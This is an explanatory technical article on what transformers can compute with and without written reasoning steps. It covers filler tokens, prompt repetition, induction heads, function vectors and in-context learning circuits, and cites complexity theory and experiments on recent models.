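Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the question lists a long series of shuffles. Someone who writes down the ball's position after each shuffle only has to do one small step at a time. A model that must answer at once has to work through the whole series within its layers, and producing a row of dots first does not add more layers.

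### What complexity theory has proved

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the mathematical results on this subject in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Most of them treat a transformer as a device that answers yes or no to inputs of any length *n*. The number of layers stays the same as *n* grows, and the number of bits used in arithmetic is proportional to log *n*. Under these assumptions, a transformer without a chain of thought can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of *n*. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a circuit of this kind and joins the circuits.

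TC⁰ includes nontrivial problems such as multiplying two long numbers, because a circuit can compute all the partial products in parallel. Filler tokens cannot take a transformer outside TC⁰ as long as their number grows no faster than a power of *n*, since a question followed by dots is just a longer input to the same circuits. They can still help within the class, and *Thinking Without Words* (2026) cites several studies in which they extend what a transformer can express.

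With a chain of thought, what a transformer can compute depends on how the number of written steps grows with *n*. If it grows only as log *n*, the transformer remains within TC⁰. If it grows in proportion to *n*, the transformer can recognise every regular language, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Regular languages are patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check, and the cup problem is one of them. If the number of steps can grow as any power of *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. That last result assumes simplified attention, shared equally among the highest-scoring positions.

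The cup problem is also a standard example of how written steps help a model. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that transformers of fixed depth can solve a version of it at every length only with a chain of thought. The proof assumes the widely believed conjecture that circuits whose depth grows with log *n* can solve problems that TC⁰ circuits cannot. In their experiments, accuracy without written steps was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing among five options.

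As of August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed it as an open question whether TC⁰ already contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. If it did, much of the advantage attributed to written steps would disappear. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, avoid this uncertainty by comparing transformers that all write steps. They prove, without any unproved conjecture, that slightly more steps always make additional problems solvable:

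CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)) for every ε > 0

CoT(r(n)) is the class of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve with a number of steps proportional to r(n). The proof starts from known simulations between transformers and Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Any problem that a transformer solves in *t* steps, a Turing machine solves in at most about t³, and a transformer can imitate a Turing machine step for step. This gives a chain of classes, each contained in the next:

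CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t³) ⊆ CoT(t³) ⊆ TIME(t⁹) ⊆ CoT(t⁹)

If *t* steps were as powerful as t⁹ steps, TIME(t³) would equal TIME(t⁹), which contradicts a theorem from 1965. So t⁹ steps are more powerful than *t*. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues pad the input with meaningless symbols, which the transformer can write itself. The padding makes a fixed number of steps smaller relative to the input. This lets them show that if raising the exponent from 1 to 1+ε added no power, raising it from 1+ε to 1+2ε would add none either. Repeating the argument would make *t* steps as powerful as t⁹, which is impossible. Their theorem requires r(n) to be at least *n*, so it does not apply to chains of thought shorter than the question.

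These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but real models have fixed sizes. A model could in principle combine shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand shuffles would need only ten rounds, which might fit in a model with 96 layers. Merrill and Sabharwal add that their positive results show what some set of weights could do, but not that training would find those weights. Experiments are needed to tell whether an existing model can use extra positions.

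### Forcing a model to answer at once

Early experiments found no benefit from filler tokens in models without special training. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that many newer models do benefit. He tested models on up to 3,000 arithmetic expressions, each with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. He also used 907 fairly easy competition problems, most of them from a contest for American middle schools.

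Each prompt began with ten solved examples and told the model to give only a number, with no reasoning. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:", so that the next token had to belong to the answer. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to some limit followed the problem. In the repetition condition, the prompt stated the problem several times.

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, solved 45% of the competition problems with the plain prompt. It solved 51% when the prompt either included filler counting to 300 or stated the problem five times. On arithmetic, stating the problem ten times raised its accuracy from 46% to 60%. A single extra copy raised it to 55%, and going from ten copies to forty added nothing. Very long filler was often worse than a moderate amount.

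The results varied widely between models. The table gives accuracy in percent, with arithmetic figures from a separate run that used ten statements of the problem or filler counting to 100:

| Model | Arithmetic: plain | Repeated | Filler | Competition: plain | Repeated | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 | 46–47 | 53.7 | 53.3 |
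| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2 | 15.5 | 15.0 | 31.6 | 35.8 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7 | 13.5 | 14.2 | 20.9 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 19.2 | 19.1 | 18.4 |

Neither method measurably improved the results of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 or Claude Haiku 4.5, although Haiku 4.5 was newer than several models that did improve. Greenblatt suggests that models start to benefit from repetition above some threshold of general ability. Haiku 4.5 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it did better on the plain competition problems than Claude Opus 3, which benefited.

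Oddly, filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on arithmetic from 53% to 32%, even though repetition raised it to 68% and filler helped the model on the competition problems. A later paper, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), offers a possible explanation. It found that filler made of words, such as lists of animals or colours, reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from about 90% to almost zero. The model had stopped giving short answers and was producing long text instead. Gemini's drop may also have had more to do with the form of its answers than with its arithmetic, but nobody has checked.

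The filler tokens themselves, rather than the wording around them, produced the gains, at least for this model. In the comments below the article, a reader asked whether Claude had treated the longer prompt as a sign that it should try to be correct. Greenblatt tested this on the competition problems. Accuracy was 50.4% without the sentence that explained the filler, and 51.1% when the prompt described the numbers as "distractor tokens", the same as with the usual prompt. When the prompt told Claude to expect filler but contained none, accuracy was 45.8%, close to the plain score. Dots and placeholder Latin worked about as well as numbers.

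The gain from filler is small compared with the gain from written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems when it could reason for up to 12,000 tokens. Filler raised its score from 45.2% to 51.0%, about 13% of the improvement that written reasoning gave.

Greenblatt also warns that filler may help only with arithmetic. Both sets of problems involve a lot of it, and a model could fail a word problem because of sums that a person would find easy. Later experiments make it unlikely that filler helps only with arithmetic. When Greenblatt tested questions that chain three facts together, counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. Baherwani and colleagues found that all 17 kinds of filler they tried helped Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code. Better arithmetic could still account for the whole gain on competition problems.

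Baherwani and colleagues also repeated the basic experiment on 13 models with 1,000 problems per task. Using a count to 100 as filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic, close to Greenblatt's figures, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. Several models improved on only one task, and GLM-5 did not improve significantly on either. GPT-5.5 scored above 98% on both tasks without filler, so these problems now leave the strongest models little room to improve.

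### Repeating the question

Repeating a prompt gives the model extra positions, as filler does, but it also changes what those positions contain. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the vectors for the first part of a prompt can't reflect what comes later. If a list of fifty names comes before the question "What's the 25th name?", the model processes every name without any information about the question. In a second copy of the prompt, the names come after the first copy of the question, so their vectors can reflect it.

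Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven models that were popular in early 2025 and told them not to reason. Repeating the whole prompt significantly improved performance in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly reduced it. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on the list of names rose from 21% to 97%. In multiple-choice tests, the gains were larger when the options came before the question, as the explanation predicts.

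Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help. Most of these models were older or smaller than the ones that benefited from filler in Greenblatt's experiment, so this result supports Greenblatt's finding that repetition is more reliable for weaker models. Repetition made little difference when Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Models that write out their reasoning often begin by restating the question anyway.

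In an earlier experiment on three question-answering datasets, Shaier (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, repeated only the question and not the rest of the prompt, and found that this neither helped nor hurt. This may be because the passages that contained the answers appeared only once, so the model had no second chance to process them with the question in view.

### What happens at the filler positions

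Higher scores show that filler can help, but not what the model does with it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose questions with a clear intermediate result, such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?". They placed filler between the question and the word "Answer:", and included filler in the solved examples too.

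On questions like the one about Mozart, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, it rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi's rose from 18% to 36%. Both models also improved at a task that involves no arithmetic, which was to give a particular letter in, for example, the name of a state's capital. DeepSeek gained only three points on questions that required adding two facts. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense because those positions cannot attend to a question that comes after them.

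The researchers then measured attention in DeepSeek. Without filler, the answer position directed up to 15.8% of its attention to the question, peaking at layer 40. With filler, that share fell to 3–4%, while 13–18% went to the filler. The filler positions attended to the question and to each other. Information from the question was therefore reaching the answer largely through the filler.

Brauer and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to see what the filler positions held. The method converts a vector from the residual stream partway through the model into token scores, as the model normally does only after the last layer. The highest-scoring tokens roughly indicate what the vector encodes. When the answer was the sum of two facts, the first fact appeared in the early filler positions and the second in later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When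 the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually still there but the sum was missing.

The equations show how filler differs from a chain of thought. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared in successive layers at the answer position, and with filler they appeared in the same layer order but across many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler seems to spread the usual single-pass calculation over more positions, as expected of tokens that add width but no depth. The comparison was made by eye on a single task, so it can't establish that the two processes are entirely different.

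A vector may encode a value that the model never uses. To test for this, the researchers took the stored keys and values at the filler positions from one question and inserted them into a run on another. The two questions in each pair involved adding the same number to different facts. The transplant raised the first question's answer from about 96th to about 11th among the tokens the model might produce for the second. The model actually gave the first question's answer in only 13% of cases. When the questions were systems of equations, it did so in 6% of cases and more often gave a wrong answer that matched neither question.

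The location of the information also matters. In the task with two facts, the researchers transplanted only the 12 filler positions where the first fact was easiest to detect. This produced 93% of the change in rank that came from transplanting the whole filler region. The other 41 positions had little effect.

Brauer and colleagues could also recover the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the model, subtracted the average over all questions, and added up each token's scores. A second language model, given the 50 highest-scoring tokens but not the question, then guessed what the first model had been computing. Its top two guesses contained the right values for 82–94% of correctly answered questions. Using the token scores alone, without the second model, the figure was 35–85%. The tasks were chosen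 to have intermediate results that a token can name, so the method might recover much less from other kinds of computation.

These experiments are good evidence that the two models do useful work at the filler positions, but this may not explain every gain from filler. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, and filler still improved performance on multiplication when the prompt had no solved examples. The filler positions couldn't have been working on the question because they had no access to it, so the added tokens must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how attention is distributed.

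### Learning to use filler through training

Some large models can use filler text, such as a row of dots, to solve problems better, though no one trained them to do so. This ability has proved difficult to teach. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers on tasks such as deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The models learned to use dots before the answer to solve problems they otherwise could not, but only when the training data also included written solutions whose steps could all happen in parallel, each checking one combination of numbers independently of the others. Ordinary solutions, in which each line builds on the last, did not teach the models to use dots.

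The difficulty probably lies in the training signal. If the data contain only questions, dots and answers, training can reduce error only at the answer. From that one signal, passed back through attention, the model has to learn a different computation for each of many identical dots. Written parallel steps provide an error at every position, which trains the model in what to compute at each one. Brauer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which models that had special pause tokens throughout pretraining improved on a range of tests, while adding the tokens only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

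Baherwani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, which benefits from filler only in some settings, using both main methods, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither gave the model a lasting benefit from filler at test time, though reinforcement learning improved its performance on the tasks and gave it strong preferences for some kinds of filler over others. Prompting can therefore elicit an ability in certain models that fine-tuning has so far failed to create in this one. The fine-tuning result comes from a single model, though, and a better training signal might succeed, as it did for Pfau and colleagues.

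### Written steps and bare answers

The larger gains come from having the model write out its steps, and researchers first obtained them with prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, on grade-school word problems. PaLM solved 18% of the problems when the prompt contained eight solved examples that gave only the answers, and 57% when the examples included the working. GPT-3 had reached 33% after fine-tuning on thousands of such problems, and 55% when a second trained model picked the best of many attempts.

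Eight examples in a prompt had therefore done better than fine-tuning on a full training set, and the result attracted wide attention. The comparison was not a fair test of the two methods, because PaLM has three times as many weights as GPT-3. It also could not show whether written steps help, because the fine-tuned GPT-3 had learned from worked solutions too. The rise from 18% to 57% is more informative, because it came from one model with unchanged weights.

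*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced that set of problems, had already tested fine-tuning without the steps. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights solved 20.6% of the problems after fine-tuning on full solutions, but 5.2% after fine-tuning on the final answers alone.

The reason is clear from the training objective. If *z* stands for whatever the model writes before its answer, which may be nothing, then:

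P(answer | question) = sum over z of P(z | question) × P(answer | question, z)

Supervised fine-tuning on bare answers trains the model to produce the answer as its first tokens. This raises the probability that *z* is empty and lowers the probability of every other *z*, including those that lead to correct answers. The training may also make the model better at answering immediately, but the model then has to do the whole calculation with only one forward pass per token of the answer.

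Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 45% of competition problems when it had to answer at once and 91% when it could reason first. If fine-tuning on bare answers taught such a model always to answer at once, the training would have to double its immediate accuracy to make up for the lost steps. A tester who saw the fine-tuned score rise from 45% to 60% might conclude that training had drawn out hidden ability, even though the original model could do much better if allowed to reason first.

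Fine-tuning can also teach a model to write out its reasoning steps. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, so users rarely have to ask for it. The training rewards correct answers, and longer reasoning tends to produce more of them. An instruction such as "think step by step" therefore helps these models less than it helped PaLM, and an evaluator who wants an immediate answer has to turn the reasoning off.

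Training a model to answer without written steps doesn't always lose the benefit of those steps. In a 2024 experiment that Baherwani and colleagues describe, Deng, Choi and Shieber fine-tuned a model on full solutions, then removed the steps a few at a time. The model ended up solving more than half of the same kind of grade-school problems without writing any steps. The calculations for those problems evidently fit within the model's layers, and removing the steps gradually allowed training to move them there.

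## Which circuits do examples in a prompt put to work?

Solved examples in a prompt can affect the answer only through attention, so researchers have looked for the attention heads that carry their influence. The main method is ablation, which removes a head's contribution during a forward pass, usually by replacing its output with the average over other text. If the model then fails at something it could do before, the head was helping. A circuit is a group of components that work together. The best-understood circuit copies material from earlier in the prompt, and others pass on a summary of the task that the examples show.

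### Building an induction head

Suppose a prompt ends with the invented words "mip tol rax mip", and each word is one token. A good guess for the next token is "tol", because it followed "mip" the first time. The model can't have learned this pair in pretraining, so the prediction has to come from the prompt. An induction head makes this prediction with the help of another head in an earlier layer.

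The earlier head, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and writes down which token it found there. The vector at "tol" then records two things: that this token is "tol", and that "mip" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the final "mip" and compares it with keys that encode what came before each position. Suppose a match scores 6 and anything else scores 0. Softmax then divides the head's attention as follows:

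| Position | Token | Record of what came before | Score against "mip" | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mip | nothing | 0 | 0.2% |
| 2 | tol | mip | 6 | 99.3% |
| 3 | rax | tol | 0 | 0.2% |
| 4 | mip | rax | 0 | 0.2% |

The value at position 2 encodes "tol", and the head's output raises the score of "tol" as the next token. Without the earlier head, the key at position 2 would contain nothing about "mip", and the match would fail. An ordinary transformer therefore needs at least two layers to do this. The circuit stores no word pairs, so it works on any tokens.

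This mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers and feed-forward blocks, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). One complication is that different tokens may have followed the same token in different contexts, so matching a single token isn't enough. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies earlier heads that match the wider context. Ablating just one of them substantially weakened an induction head's attention to the right successor.

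### Matching by meaning

A prompt might list the French words "chien, maison, pain", and then the translations of the first two, "dog, house". The next word should be "bread", but a head can't find it by looking for an earlier "house", because there isn't one. But if earlier layers give "house" and "maison" similar vectors, a head can match the two by meaning, attend to the word after "maison", and pass on the meaning of "pain". Later layers can then turn that meaning into the English word "bread".

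*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a head that behaves much like this in a model with 13 billion weights. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the word in the earlier version that corresponded to the next word, even where the word order differed. It also copied random tokens exactly. Another head handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. That head directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type.

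In larger models, different heads tend to specialise in exact copying and in copying by meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) ranked the heads of four models by how much they helped to copy random tokens, then ranked them again for whole words. The two rankings had little overlap at the top. They then tested the models on lists of ten words followed by a parallel list. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the whole-word heads reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but did not affect exact copying. Ablating the random-token heads destroyed the copying of nonsense but left translation intact. With 32 of the random-token heads ablated, the model paraphrased sentences it previously copied word for word. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

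### The early case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads, including ones that match by meaning, might be responsible for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much easier text becomes to predict as the context grows:

score = average loss at the 50th token − average loss at the 500th token

A score of 0.4 nats (units of natural logarithm) means the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at the 500th position as at the 50th.

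Across the 34 models studied, the in-context learning score rose abruptly early in training, from below 0.15 nats before about 2.5 billion tokens to roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

This timing could be a coincidence, or both changes could have a common cause, so the researchers altered the architecture. They let each head mix the key at one position with the key at the position before it:

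new key_j = a × key_j + (1 − a) × key_(j−1)

Training sets *a*, which lies between 0 and 1. The mixing replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer can contain an induction head. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without the change.

Ablation gave the strongest evidence. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The results for small models with feed-forward blocks were harder to interpret, because those blocks can interact with attention. The researchers ran no ablations on their full-scale models, where the evidence was mostly correlational. They acknowledged that models might learn many ways to combine heads across layers at that point in training, and that induction might be only the most visible. Their score also measures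 prediction of ordinary text rather than learning a task from a few solved examples.

### A task as a vector

Many few-shot tasks can't be done by copying. The prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" doesn't contain the answer, "Yellow". The model has to infer that the task is to name a colour and retrieve the colour of corn from its weights.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model summarises the task in a single vector. They ran the examples with an unrelated query, such as "Plum →", and saved the vector at the final arrow from a middle layer. Then they gave the model only "Corn →", without examples, and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with the saved one. On 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, models with 2.8 billion to 30 billion weights kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the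 prompt. Without the vector or the examples, accuracy was 10–20%.

The saved vector could override the examples in the prompt. When those examples put verbs in the past tense but the inserted vector came from examples that added "-ing", the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of conflicting tasks, it performed the inserted vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. Decoding the vectors into tokens sometimes produced words that described the task but were not in the prompt, such as "English" for translation from French.

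Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the summary to particular heads. They recorded each head's average output over correct prompts for a task. Next, they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and restored one head's average output at a time. A head scored well if restoring its output made the correct answer more probable. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the best-scoring heads:

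function vector for a task = sum over selected heads of (the head's average output on that task)

For GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, ten heads out of 448 were enough. The table shows accuracy over six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English–French translation, when the researchers added the function vector about a third of the way up the model:

| Model | Query alone | Query and function vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples and function vector |
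|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The test included only questions that each model had answered correctly with ten examples. With that performance as the ceiling, the function vector alone closed 55% of the gap in GPT-J and 82% in Llama 2. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J almost never produced an antonym, but with the antonym vector it did 68% of the time.

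A function vector can't contain the answers, because it is the same for every query and the test words were new. It also had little effect when Todd and colleagues added it in the late layers, where it should still have worked if it simply raised the scores of likely answers. It seems to start a computation that later layers carry out.

Each example contributes to the function vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, let the model attend to one example at a time and extracted a function vector from each. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the one from the full prompt. When two-thirds of the examples fit more than one task, the relevant heads attended more to the unambiguous ones, particularly if the examples could attend to each other. This is a reason to choose examples that rule out other readings of the task.

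Instructions seem to use partly different circuits from examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted vectors from instructions instead of examples, and these vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The heads involved were mostly different from those used for examples, and using both vectors together helped. A tester who tries only instructions or only examples may therefore leave some of these circuits unused.

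### Which heads matter most

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They removed 1% to 20% of the heads, starting with the highest-scoring of each type, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing function-vector heads hurt performance more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size.

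Some heads score highly on both measures, so the researchers repeated the test without removing any head in the top 2% for the other type. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads now hurt performance about as little as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues. In models above about 345 million weights, removing induction heads changed the 50th-versus-500th-token score more than removing function-vector heads did. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a standard model and two variants. In all three, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more, while induction heads mattered more for predicting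 tokens late in a long text.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, had found a much larger role for induction heads in few-shot learning. One of their tasks was to label four-letter strings "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B scored 91.3%:

| Heads removed from Llama-3-8B | Induction heads | Random heads in the same layers |
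|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59.7% | 85.9% |
| 3% | 51.5% | 79.7% |

The researchers also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. Accuracy fell to 65.3% when they did this to the top 1% of heads and to 58.7% for the top 3%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Most of the damage from removing the heads therefore came from losing the induction pattern.

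Model size doesn't explain the conflict, because Llama-3-8B is larger than any model that Yin and Steinhardt tested. Crosbie and Shutova did not spare heads that also carry function vectors, which may explain part of the conflict. The tasks also differ. The model has to retrieve "Foo" and "Bar" from the examples because they mean nothing outside the prompt, but it has to retrieve a capital city or an antonym from its weights, so induction heads may well matter more for arbitrary labels.

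Ablation can also understate what heads do, because other heads may compensate. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated up to 63.7% of a model's gain from repeated text, but only 4.7% in GPT-2-medium and 3.6% in GPT-2-large. Attention also isn't the whole mechanism. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that in eight small models, removing the feed-forward block in the same layer as the top induction head damaged copying at least about as much as removing the head did. A block is much larger than a head, though, so the comparison is uneven.

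The two types of head may be related. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. The researchers suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. The induction mechanism may not need to be strong, however. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that leaving selected tokens out of the training signal reduced copying accuracy by 66–89%, but the models still learned more abstract tasks from examples.

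### Inducing a new function

The tasks so far mostly use familiar mappings, which could have appeared in a model's training data. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) uses one that is rare at best: "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where the answer is 7. All six models tested could do this to some degree, and two were nearly perfect with eight examples.

The researchers traced the extra step in Gemma-2, a Google model with 9 billion weights. They propose that the early layers prepare the ordinary answer, 2, at the equals sign in "1+1=". The next token is 3, and previous-token heads at that position record the mismatch. When the model reaches "3+3=", another set of heads attends to the earlier answers, retrieves the mismatch and adds one to the ordinary sum. The circuit resembles an induction head, but it carries over a change to the answer instead of a token.

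Six of the retrieving heads were essential. With 16 examples, Gemma-2 gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced those six heads' outputs with the ones they produced on a prompt of ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. Each head supplied only part of the function. For a sum of *x*, one raised the score of *x* + 1, another lowered the score of *x* − 1, and another raised the scores of all digits above *x*.

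Gemma-2 used the same heads for other shifts, such as moving a multiple-choice answer one letter along or a letter two places down the alphabet. These heads also contributed to addition in base 8. The model got 93% of sums without a carry right, but these sums, such as 60+16=76, are the same in base 8 and base 10. It got only 14–16% right when a carry required a correction. The model had picked up the correction but not when to apply it, and a single accuracy figure over all the sums would have hidden this.

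### A full circuit for labelling sentences

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced a circuit from examples to answer for one simple task, in which the model has to label a new sentence after seeing, for example, complaints labeled "bar" and compliments labeled "foo". In Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the vector at its label, so the vector at "bar" records that it followed a complaint. At the end of the prompt, two heads encode the class of the new sentence. About 90 heads in the upper layers then find labels with a matching record and copy them. These are in effect induction heads that match "followed a complaint" instead of "followed mip". No step resembles gradient descent, which some researchers have proposed as the mechanism of in-context learning.

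Removing 20 of the copying heads roughly halved the odds of the correct label over the wrong one, while removing 20 random heads made almost no difference. Another two dozen heads work against whichever label appeared most recently. Removing those raised the odds about fourfold but left the model biased towards the last label in the prompt. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) similarly reports that some function-vector heads in smaller models support the correct answer and others partly cancel that support.

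The copying heads in this circuit stay mostly inactive until some label in the prompt has appeared twice. Qwen3-4B gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. Someone who tested it with only one example per class would conclude that it could hardly do the task. This threshold effect is much weaker in Llama-3.2-3B.

Gao and Gao found the same parts in four sizes of Qwen3. For the table, they removed heads one at a time and added up the effects. The margin is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. In the last column, the label words contradict their usual meanings. For example, "food" marks sentences about animals.

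| Weights | Copying heads | Combined effect of removing each | Largest single effect, as a share of the margin | Margin with contradictory labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 70 | −2.1 | 22% | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 48 | −2.6 | 18% | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 89 | −4.7 | 18% | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 103 | −5.9 | 15% | +1.05 |

Larger models depend more on these heads as a group and less on any one of them. They are also better at following the examples when the label words suggest the opposite answer. In the 4-billion-parameter model, most of the circuit's effect remained after instruction tuning.

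### What a few examples can redirect

These experiments help explain how a short prompt can change so much. The examples select one of the routines the model learned in pretraining, and the prompt also supplies the routine's inputs, such as the word to translate or the labels to choose from. Picking one task out of a thousand takes only about ten bits of information, so a few tokens can redirect a large computation. Gemma-2 could give off-by-one answers without relearning addition, because its existing circuit for sums kept running and the examples changed only what happened to the result.

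Nobody has shown that the same circuits account for complex reasoning in frontier models. Most of the evidence comes from open models with fewer than 20 billion weights, on tasks whose answers are only one or a few tokens long. Even for those tasks, the explanation is incomplete. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, published in April 2026, describes four different circuits in small transformers and notes that no one had yet found the circuit behind task vectors in large models. Gao and Gao's circuit, from November, covers only the choice between two labels.

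Examples also can't select a routine if the model doesn't compute the information the routine uses. Gao and Gao found that models never learned some rules from the prompt, such as one based on a word's third letter, however many examples it contained. The models did not represent these features in a form that the circuit could use. When the researchers wrote the missing class information into the model's vectors by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The lookup already worked, but examples alone could not supply the information it had to match.

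## Is learning from a prompt a hidden form of gradient descent?

Gao and Gao found no step resembling gradient descent in the circuit they traced. Some researchers have concluded that in-context learning is a form of fine-tuning, which holds up fairly well for small transformers trained on regression problems but poorly for pretrained language models. They base this on the finding that, under simplified conditions, an attention layer that processes solved examples gives exactly the prediction that a model would give after one step of training on them. If they were right, it would be hard to see how a prompt could ever draw out more than fine-tuning does.

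### One training step in an attention layer

The argument starts from linear regression, in which a model predicts a number *y* from a list of numbers *x*. The prediction is w · x, where *w* is a list of weights, and training tries to reduce the squared errors:

loss(w) = ½ × sum over i of (w · x_i − y_i)²

The gradient of this loss is the sum of (w · x_i − y_i) x_i. If all the weights start at zero, the gradient is minus the sum of y_i x_i. One step of gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way, so with a step size of *s* the new weights are *s* times the sum of y_i x_i. The prediction for a new input is then:

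prediction = s × sum over i of y_i (x_i · x_query)

Linear attention is ordinary attention without the softmax. Its output is:

output = sum over i of value_i (key_i · query)

The two formulas are the same if each key is x_i, each value is s × y_i and the query is x_query. The layer therefore outputs the prediction that a trained regression model would make, even though the layer's own weights haven't changed.

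Suppose the examples are (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3, the step size is 1 and the query is (1, 1). The query has a dot product of 1 with each example's input, so the attention layer outputs 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5. One step of gradient descent from zero produces the weights (2, 3), which also give (2, 3) · (1, 1) = 5.

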